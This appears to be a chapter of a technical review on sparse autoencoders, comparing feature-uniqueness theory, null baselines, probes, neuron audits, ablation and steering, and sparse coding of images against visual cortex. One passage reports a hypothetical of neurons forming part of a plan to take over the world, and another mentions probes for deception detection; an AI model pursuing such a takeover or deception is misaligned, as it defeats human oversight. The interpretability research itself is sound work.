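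In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for matches between individual latents from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector. Of the roughly 131,000 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and a genus of milkvetch plants.

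Such specific matches are unlikely to be coincidences, though they make up only 8% of the dictionary at the stricter threshold. They could still reflect the texts more than the models. Texts about milkvetch share a distinctive vocabulary, so any sparse description of the same texts might include a latent for milkvetch.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer a theory that would explain both the agreement and the disagreement. They suppose that a network has a fixed list of $M$ atomic features, and that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of them with positive strengths. They then ask when another dictionary could describe the same activations equally well. Their uniqueness theorem makes two further assumptions:

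- **No confusion.** Different combinations of up to $K$ features never produce the same activation, or nearly the same one. Any rival dictionary has to meet the same kind of condition.
- **Rich data.** Every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely.

Under these assumptions, no rival dictionary, however large, can describe every activation with fewer than $K$ latents at a time. A rival with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them. A rival with the same $M$ and $K$ is the same dictionary with its latents in a different order.

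The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. Earlier, a single latent for "red triangle" could replace separate latents for "red" and "triangle" because both features always had strength 1. If red has strength 0.3 on one input and 0.9 on another while triangle stays at 0.5, no single direction can reproduce both inputs. The assumption therefore excludes data on which features can be combined without making the reconstruction worse. It also excludes hierarchies, since "dog" never occurs without "animal".

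Older results establish uniqueness for dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, and Song and colleagues apply one, a theorem by Hillar and Sommer, to TopK autoencoders. The theorem requires near-perfect reconstruction of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitable inputs, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active. Even 16 latents with three active would require 940,800 inputs. A real dictionary would require far more than any dataset could hold, so Song and colleagues treat agreement on language models as an empirical finding and not a consequence of the theorem.

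Real autoencoders are also too small and imperfect for the uniqueness theorem. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present. An autoencoder with $m$ latents recovers the atom if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum adds up the frequencies of all the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. As $m$ grows, this sum shrinks and more of the common atoms pass the test, so larger dictionaries should keep what smaller ones found and add rarer features.

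The principle applies only when the loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible, the number of active latents is right, and, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs in the data without the other. Plascencia's failed runs had far too many active latents, so they are not counterexamples.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so for a dictionary 32 times as large, it covers fewer than six times as many atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

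### Three tests of the theory

They tested three predictions with TopK autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary persist in every larger one. Of the 4,096 latents in one dictionary, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger sizes. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead of directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. However, the constant $C$ is unknown, so the theory sets no minimum share, and even a result of 30% would not have refuted it.

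The second prediction is that autoencoders trained on different data share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on the pair of collections. For PCA the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections alone does not produce this much overlap. But PCA is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate its directions a good deal. If the dictionaries started from the same random weights, as Gemma Scope's did, that would also explain some of the overlap.

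The third prediction is about hierarchies, for which Peng and colleagues prove a separate, weaker theorem. It guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs for both parent and child, though their directions may still be mixtures. They use a parent, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat", to explain how splitting proceeds. With room for one latent, the best choice is a blend that is active on every pet. With room for two, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" are better, so no single latent covers all pets. With room for three, a general "pet" latent can return.

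They found such a case in words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the best latent for "a" was active:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent on most of those words. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the general latent and the specific ones. Across three hierarchies (prefixes, places and species), average F1 at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes.

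The parent may have come back because more latents were active, rather than because the dictionary was larger. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents with dictionary size, from 32 at the small sizes to 128 at the two largest. When they gave the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They accept that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on low L0. Overly strict sparsity may also explain why absorption grew with dictionary size in SAEBench, where the number of active latents did not rise in step with the dictionary.

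All three tests used embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing other representations next, such as the residual stream of a language model. The low figures from Paulo and Belrose come from a language model's feedforward layers, which the tests also did not cover.

### Whether more data brings agreement

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, approach the question through the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction levelled off early. On Gemma-2-2B, the reduced-data autoencoders recovered almost as much of the model's predictive performance as the reference, with an average difference of less than one percentage point even at 5 million. The latents themselves took much longer to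 match. The table gives the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard:

| Training activations | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | L1 penalty, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures may overstate how much independent runs agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. One of these two pairs has an alignment below 0.2, and its two descriptions share little beyond mathematical expressions, so the match may be left over from the shared starting weights. The comparison also lacks a second reference run with a new seed, which would show how much agreement 500 million activations can produce.

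The amount of training data can explain why the two 2026 papers report such different overlap. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of latents persist across autoencoders trained on plenty of data, while Ghosh and colleagues found as few as 2% in common when they deliberately restricted the data. If atomic features exist, agreement should rise as training approaches the best solution, and it did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that reduced-data and full-data runs converge on the same features, assuming that all the best solutions share one set of features. The uniqueness theorem gives conditions under which something like that assumption would hold.

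Under the recovery principle, any suitably sparse dictionary with a low enough loss recovers the most common atoms. Yet the autoencoders trained on 5 million activations shared few latents with the reference, even though they came close to it in function. This does not contradict the principle, because Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect on the model's predictions rather than the squared error used in the theorem, and because the guarantee may cover very few latents in practice.

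The older result, from Paulo and Belrose, is harder for the atomic theory to explain. They used 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as the largest run by Ghosh and colleagues, and still found only 42% of latents shared. A defender of the theory could attribute the rest to rare features or a poor choice of sparsity. Testing that explanation would require repeating the size comparison on the layers that Paulo and Belrose studied, with a new seed for every dictionary and several values of L0.

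## Checking against baselines and by intervention

A latent can appear in two runs and correlate with a label without being a feature of the network. To judge such results, a researcher needs a null baseline, which shows what a dictionary would score if it had learned nothing meaningful. If partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones, a high score is weak evidence of learning.

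### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Guessing is the simplest baseline, but it is too easy to beat. A trained model's activations contain so much information that even a random direction will separate some inputs from others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping one part random:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
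- **Softly frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. After every training step, the procedure moves any direction that has strayed too far back within the limit.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights are random and never change, which fixes in advance the kind of input each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder.

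The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens, with the data in the same order for every autoencoder. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
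| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 random latents from each autoencoder, then use each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the best baseline scored 0.87. One latent from a softly frozen or frozen-encoder baseline was described as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which could plausibly describe a latent in a fully trained autoencoder. The frozen encoder did much worse overall, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

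Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as a match, but they quote the best baseline's score for each test. No single baseline equals full training on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the softly frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

The editing scores are also less impressive than they look. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, a JumpReLU autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for a fully trained autoencoder. Editing therefore barely worked with any of the autoencoders on that model, and near-equal scores there are uninformative.

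On Gemma, the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of full training's advantage over 0.5 on one-latent probing, but only a quarter on editing. Full training also does better more often than a reader would expect from the word "match". Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three seeds for each setting, it did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

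### How much the baselines learn

These baselines are arguably not random, because each of them trains at least half of its weights. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to make any latent respond to any direction in the activations. Probing uses only the latents' activity, so this baseline's good probing score shows that an encoder can learn useful detectors for a random dictionary. Probing therefore cannot validate the decoder directions, which researchers usually compare with reference features.

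The frozen encoder is closer to a true null for probing, since each latent responds to a random direction, yet it still reaches an accuracy of 0.64. Chance alignment could account for much of this. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given target has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. If a property separates two groups of inputs by seven standard deviations along the ideal direction, and the activations vary equally in every direction, the best-aligned latent separates the groups by 0.7 standard deviations, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.64.

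The objection is strongest for the softly frozen decoder. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ that keeps a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its starting point $\mathbf{s}$ has the form

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{s}+0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{s}$. Training can choose $\mathbf{v}$ freely, so it can give the latent a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to the starting point. If it picks the latent that happened to start closest to the feature, at a cosine of 0.1, it can reach 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. Their calculation is about exact alignment, though, and a cosine of 0.68 is still far above chance.

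They also tightened the limit to see whether the scores depended on this freedom. The table adds their frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and the fully trained autoencoder:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
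| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little when the minimum cosine similarity to the starting directions rises from 0.80 to 0.95. But when the directions cannot move at all, the editing score drops by 0.12 and explained variance drops from 0.69 to 0.43. Even 18 degrees of movement evidently makes a large difference. One possible reason is that about 160 latents are active at once. If ten of them each have a component of 0.31 along the same feature's direction, those components add up to 3.1. Their random parts point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about 3 in no particular direction. The softly frozen baseline's success on editing may therefore depend a lot on what it learned.

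Fully trained autoencoders may also stay close to their starting points, at least early in training. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions had barely changed, and it ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have confirmed, that the autoencoder gets most of its accuracy by selecting effectively from a nearly random dictionary. This would help explain why dictionaries with different seeds disagree. It would also make agreement between runs with the same seed less meaningful, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting point will typically have a cosine of 0.64 with each other, whatever they have learned.

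The objection limits what can be concluded about autoencoders, but the scores still cannot distinguish a close match from a poor one. A softly frozen latent can come no closer than about 0.68 to a typical feature, which would fail every recovery threshold discussed earlier, yet its description and editing scores are about as good as a fully trained latent's. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines and report the gap on each test.

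### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Another null baseline randomises the network and trains the autoencoder as usual. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) whose weights were still at their random starting values. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the autoencoders found features even though these networks had no learned structure.

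An untrained transformer still assigns each token its own fixed vector. If a latent's direction lies close to the vector for "snow", the latent will be active on "snow", and its description will predict its activity well even though the network has learned nothing about snow. Random attention layers also mix the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so words that tend to appear together could produce broader latents in a similar way.

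The sparse structure has at least two possible sources. Text may already have it, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics, and random layers may largely preserve it. Random layers may also add sparse structure of their own, even to inputs that have none. In either case, a latent can be readable because of the data and the architecture, even when the network is untrained. A readable latent in a trained network might therefore also describe the text and not anything the network learned to do with it.

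Whether a latent that matches a known property is evidence of learning depends on the property. An untrained network can easily reproduce the identity of a token, so a latent for a particular word is poor evidence. A chessboard position is harder to reproduce because it depends on the whole sequence of moves. In the board-game experiments, autoencoders on a chess model with random weights recovered almost nothing of the board, so the labels there had identified something that the trained network learned. Latents for abstract properties of language presumably fall in between, so a description score should come with the same score from an untrained copy of the model.

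### Linear probes and other simple tools

An autoencoder may beat a null baseline and still be less useful than a simpler tool. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, which fits a weighted sum of the activation's values to labelled examples. Probes did far better than single latents on both chess positions and the planted features of SynthSAEBench.

The encoder computes a latent's activity from the activation, so the latents cannot contain any information about the input that the activation lacks. But an autoencoder can put that information in a more convenient form. If one latent already matched a concept, a few labelled examples would be enough to find it, whereas a probe would have to fit thousands of weights. We might therefore expect autoencoders to do best where labels are scarce or the data change after training.

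Most of the evidence is against this hope. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, as evidence that autoencoders generalise poorly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods beat autoencoders at steering language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use autoencoders for practical tasks such as lie detection have generally not outperformed simpler methods.

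One reply is that these comparisons favour the probe. Training a probe for deception requires examples labelled "deceptive", so somebody must already have thought of the concept. An autoencoder needs no labels and can find a property nobody was looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* makes this distinction in its title. On this view, a dictionary could be worse than a probe at detecting every known concept and still be worth training.

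The reply is a good answer to the probe comparisons, but it makes the null baselines more important. Someone who discovers a latent has no labels to check it against, so they rely on its strongest examples or a written description. Partly random autoencoders can also produce this kind of evidence. After a discovery, the researcher therefore needs to label new inputs for the suspected concept, measure the latent's precision and recall on them, and test whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour. A probe is also useful at this point, because if it finds the concept far more reliably than the latent does, the latent helped reveal the concept but is a poor way to detect it.

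### Single neurons as a baseline

The network's own neurons are the alternative to a dictionary that takes the least compute, because they need no additional training. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they thought most neurons were unreadable. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that view of neurons in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view, and in 2023 he led an OpenAI project whose tools could interpret few neurons.

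Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a pointed V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction.

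The essay's main evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The audit counts neuron poles, apparently because a neuron's activity can go up for one kind of input and down for another. According to estimates quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is the usual pattern, superposition explains much less about neurons than the field has assumed, and the case for untangling them with a dictionary is weaker.

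The improvement since 2023 is hard to measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the OpenAI project interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points, but deciding what counts as one meaning adds much more uncertainty. Mowshowitz warns against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%. The 90% also comes from a different model, and Cammarata argues that larger models may have narrower neurons.

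Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron has one main function if related offshoots are allowed, but it does not meet the stricter standard in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that a neuron's activity follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Someone who used it to detect "iy" would get false alarms on "do it yourself".

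Nanda also worries about completeness, because a researcher can know what each neuron mostly does without knowing what a combination of them does. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active with one for socks. The objection applies equally to latents, since a researcher who can name every latent still has to work out what the active ones do together.

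Neurons have an advantage over latents when the question is whether the network uses a feature. A neuron is part of the network, and its whole activity feeds into later computations, whereas a latent belongs to a separate model trained afterwards. But this does not show which part of a neuron's activity matters. Its main role could have little effect on the output while a secondary role has a large one.

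The audit would be more convincing with a null baseline. If the same judges read random mixtures of neurons and found one main job in half of them, the audit's 90% would be much less striking. Khosla and Williams made a visual comparison of this kind when they rotated AlexNet's filters. Goodfire plans a technical companion paper, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK. For now, the dispute is a reason for researchers to report scores for a model's own neurons alongside any dictionary results.

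### Ablation and steering

None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses a particular latent. Two interventions, ablation and steering, test this more directly. In ablation, a researcher sets the latent to zero on inputs where it is active, for instance by subtracting $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the network relied on the latent, its output should change in the expected way, as it did when Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent. In steering, the researcher adds the latent's direction to the activation on inputs where the feature is absent and checks whether the output changes as though the feature were present.

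An intervention can change the target and everything else along with it, so its size alone is not enough. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures how specific the effect is:

$$\text{ablation specificity}=\frac{\text{average fall in the target feature's output}}{\text{average change in the other features' outputs}}$$

If zeroing a latent lowers the output for its feature from 0.8 to 0.1 and moves the other outputs by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 0.7 / 0.005 = 140. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as the other outputs.

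Even a specific effect does not prove that the latent is the network's own unit. Suppose the network uses a feature at strength 1, and a latent with activity 1 has a cosine of 0.6 with it. Ablating the latent removes 0.6 of the feature and will probably change the behaviour the feature controls. The softly frozen decoder allows this kind of partial match, which may be why it did well on editing. RAVEL also uses labelled examples to choose which latents to swap, so it can find a useful group even if none of the latents in it is a feature. An intervention is therefore more informative when a researcher picks the latent in advance and compares its effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

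Another weakness of steering is that the researcher chooses how strongly to add the direction, and a large enough push may produce activations that never occur naturally. A change in the output then shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they do so in normal operation. Ablation removes activity that occurs naturally, so it is better evidence that the model uses the latent, but it cannot detect anything if the latent never fires.

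### Matched latents that never fire

Bal, an independent researcher in Algiers, looked for latents of that kind in July 2026. He used a small network like the one Elhage and colleagues studied, so every feature's direction and effect on the output were known. The network had to represent 32 features, each present in 5% of inputs, in eight dimensions. Training gave more importance to features earlier in the list, and the network kept 22 features and dropped the other ten.

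He then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on its activations. With four latents active, all 22 features matched a latent at an absolute cosine of 0.90 or more. With 13 active, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations better but matched the features much less well, and he used it as the degraded case. For each feature, he presented inputs containing only that feature and checked whether the nearest latent fired. He calls a match causally inert if the latent never fired.

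According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of matches with a cosine of 0.90 or above were inert in the degraded autoencoder, compared with 9% in the well-trained one. The 77% figure represents 17 of the 22 features in the first experiment, and it is misleading because it counts each feature's nearest latent regardless of cosine. Only about 11% of features in that autoencoder had a match at 0.90 or above, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 as having passed that threshold, at 0.92.

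He later repeated the experiment with the calculations fixed so that they would always give the same result. The rerun reports the inert matches among those that met the threshold:

| | 4 latents active | 13 latents active |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Inert matches among these | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

The autoencoder with 13 active latents went from matching about a tenth of the features to matching 18 of 22. Bal attributes the changed counts to training ending at different weights. But the change is large for the same settings, which is a reason not to rely on either percentage. On a different computer, the second column showed 19 matches and four inert ones.

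The five inert matches in the rerun had absolute cosines from 0.986 to 0.9998. They all occurred because the absolute cosine counts opposite directions as a match. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998 with each other. The latent that points along feature 1 was the nearest match for both, but it fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

Taking the sign into account would have prevented all five of these errors. The rerun is therefore better evidence against using the absolute cosine than against matching by direction in general. It also leaves open whether feature 8 had a latent of its own. The opposite latent does not activate on inputs with feature 8, so other latents must reconstruct them. One of these may point almost exactly along feature 8 and have narrowly come second in the search.

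The better evidence against relying on direction comes from two inert matches, one at 0.92 in the first run and an extra one at 0.924 on the other computer. Bal explains such cases by competition between latents. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can have a good decoder direction but an encoder signal that is always slightly too weak to be among the $k$ largest. This resembles absorption but does not require a hierarchy of features. Two borderline cases in a small network are not enough to estimate how common the problem is.

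Steering gave a different result from ablation for the opposite pairs. Ablating the latent had no effect on feature 8, because there was nothing to remove. When Bal set the same latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310. He concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for steering it, and that each use needs its own test. The encoder could never produce that negative value, though, so the effect came from the latent's direction rather than from the latent as the autoencoder uses it.

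The check that caught every inert match also takes the least work, since it needs only the encoder and some inputs on which the feature is present. Bal recommends running it before any ablation and again whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. He tried it on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, with 83 hand-written concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions in that model, so he estimated each one from the difference in average activation between eight prompts about the concept and eight others. He also lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of them was inert, which is consistent with a true rate of inert matches anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%.

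The ablation results for those seven are more worrying. Their median specificity was 1.6, so removing a matched latent affected its own concept only slightly more than other concepts. One latent was also the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for these concepts, but he accepts that the estimated directions could be the problem. Each was estimated from only 16 prompts, so they may share a component unrelated to the concepts.

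## Comparing learned image filters with cells in visual cortex

Researchers who trained sparse codes on photographs in the 1990s had no network to ablate or steer, so they compared the learned patterns with cells in visual cortex. Later work treated the resemblance they found as support for sparse methods. The resemblance can be good evidence about the brain, but it is weak evidence that a dictionary is interpretable.

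### Simple cells and Gabor functions

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of its cells responds to light only within a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. In a simple cell, the receptive field is a few long strips side by side. Light on some strips makes the cell fire more, and light on the others makes it fire less, so the cell responds best to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle.

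Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, describe these receptive fields as localised, oriented and bandpass. They are localised because each covers a small area, and oriented because the strips in each run in one direction. Bandpass means that the cell responds best to stripes within a limited range of widths.

A Gabor function has all three properties. It is a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope, and Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, writes it as

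$$h(x,y)=A\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi)$$

The coordinate $x$ runs across the stripes and $y$ runs along them, both measured from the centre of the field. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the size of the envelope, $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and $A$ is the overall strength. The phase $\varphi$ determines the symmetry. At 0 degrees, a bright stripe lies in the middle with a dark one on each side. At 90 degrees, a bright stripe lies next to a dark one, a pattern that matches an edge.

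### The 1996 experiment

Olshausen and Field started with ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square. Coarse patterns account for most of the variation in such images and would have dominated the squared error. They therefore filtered the images to even out the scales (whitening) and removed the very finest detail. They then cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels and modelled each patch $I$ as a sum of 192 learned patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions, with strengths $a_i$. Training minimised

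$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i \log\!\Big(1+\frac{a_i^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the images. The basis functions correspond to decoder directions, and the two terms make the same trade as the L1 loss of a modern sparse autoencoder. To see how the second term favours sparsity, let $\sigma$ be 1 and compare one pattern at strength 2 with two patterns at strength 1.41, which have the same total squared strength. The first costs log 5, or 1.61, and the second costs 2 × log 3, or 2.20. Unlike an autoencoder, the model has no encoder that computes the strengths in one pass. For each patch, it searches for the strengths that minimise $E$.

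Olshausen and Field first tested their algorithm on artificial images with planted features. They built the images from sparse pixels, sparse gratings or overlapping Gabor functions, and the algorithm recovered the components each time. They then trained it on about 400,000 presentations of patches from natural photographs, starting from random patterns. Most of the basis functions it learned were localised, oriented and bandpass.

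A unit's basis function can differ from its receptive field, just as a latent's decoder direction can differ from its encoder direction. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped each unit's receptive field from its responses to single spots, much as a physiologist might map a cell's. The receptive fields looked very similar to the basis functions.

Most of the comparison with real cells was made by eye, but it included two averages. The learned functions had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. This means the highest frequency in a function's range was about 2.1 times the lowest, compared with about 2.8 times for a cell. The functions were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for cells. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar".

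The result was impressive at the time because other methods had failed. Principal component analysis produces patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them resemble no known cell. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain too little information about lines and edges. Olshausen and Field show this in their companion paper with an image of squiggly lines. The lines disappeared when they generated a new image with the same statistics for pairs of pixels, but short oriented pieces of line came back when they matched the statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead.

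### Sparse networks for images

The likeness between learned filters and V1 receptive fields soon became a reason to use sparsity in computer vision. In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011), Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit attributed the popularity of sparse methods partly to this likeness and partly to evidence of sparse activity in the brain. Their examples include the 2006 model of Ranzato and colleagues, a close ancestor of today's sparse autoencoders.

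They also cite a 2007 paper by Lee, Ekanadham and Ng on deep belief networks. Such a network is a stack of layers that each learn, without labels, to model the activity of the layer below. Because of an added sparsity constraint, the first layer learned filters like those of V1. Lee and colleagues then compared the second layer, which combined edges into contours and corners, with recordings from V2, the next visual area.

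These comparisons gave sparse networks some scientific appeal, but two sets of striped patches can look alike even when they differ considerably. A stricter comparison requires measuring the shape of each filter and of each cell's receptive field.

### Measuring the shapes

Ringach supplied such numbers for macaque monkeys. He showed the animals a rapid sequence of gratings with different orientations, widths and phases, and calculated each cell's receptive field from the gratings that tended to precede its firing. An eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree can spoil such a measurement, so he discarded 37 of 107 measurements and kept 70 cells. He then fitted a Gabor function to each receptive field and summarised its shape with two numbers:

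$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

Two numbers give the width and length of the receptive field's envelope in cycles of its wave. Moving, rotating or enlarging the receptive field changes neither number, so large and small receptive fields with the same shape are plotted at the same point.

The first number largely determines how many stripes a receptive field contains. When the phase is 0, the envelope reduces the $k$-th stripe out from the centre to about $e^{-k^2/8n_x^2}$ of the central stripe's strength:

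| $n_x$ | First stripe on each side | Second | Third | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | A single blob |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 | A bar with two clear flanks |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | A patch of many stripes |

The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve running from blob-shaped receptive fields near the origin towards fields with several long stripes. Ringach compared them with filters from two models, a later version of Olshausen's sparse coding network and independent component analysis (ICA), which learns filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible.

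Comparing learned features with cells requires distinguishing a basis function from a receptive field. For example, if the basis functions in a space of two pixels are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the filters that recover their strengths from an image are the rows of the inverse matrix, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first filter has a cosine of 0.8 with its own basis function because it has to cancel the overlap with the second basis function. Ringach therefore compared the cells with ICA's filters and with simulated receptive-field maps of the sparse coding units.

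Gabor functions fitted both models' filters well, but the distributions of the filters' shapes differed from those of the cells. Almost all the filters had more stripes than the cells, and the ICA filters were nearly identical in shape. Neither model produced a significant number of blobs, which are common in macaque V1. The two bandwidths that Olshausen and Field gave in 1996 had already suggested the difference in stripes. If these bandwidths were measured at half the peak response, they correspond to an $n_x$ of about 0.51 for the learned functions and 0.39 for the cells.

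The results for phase were more mixed. The macaque cells clustered near the two symmetric cases, 0 and 90 degrees, and the sharply tuned cells tended towards 90. Sparse coding units also tended towards 90, so the model matched the cells with clearly striped receptive fields but not those with blob-shaped ones.

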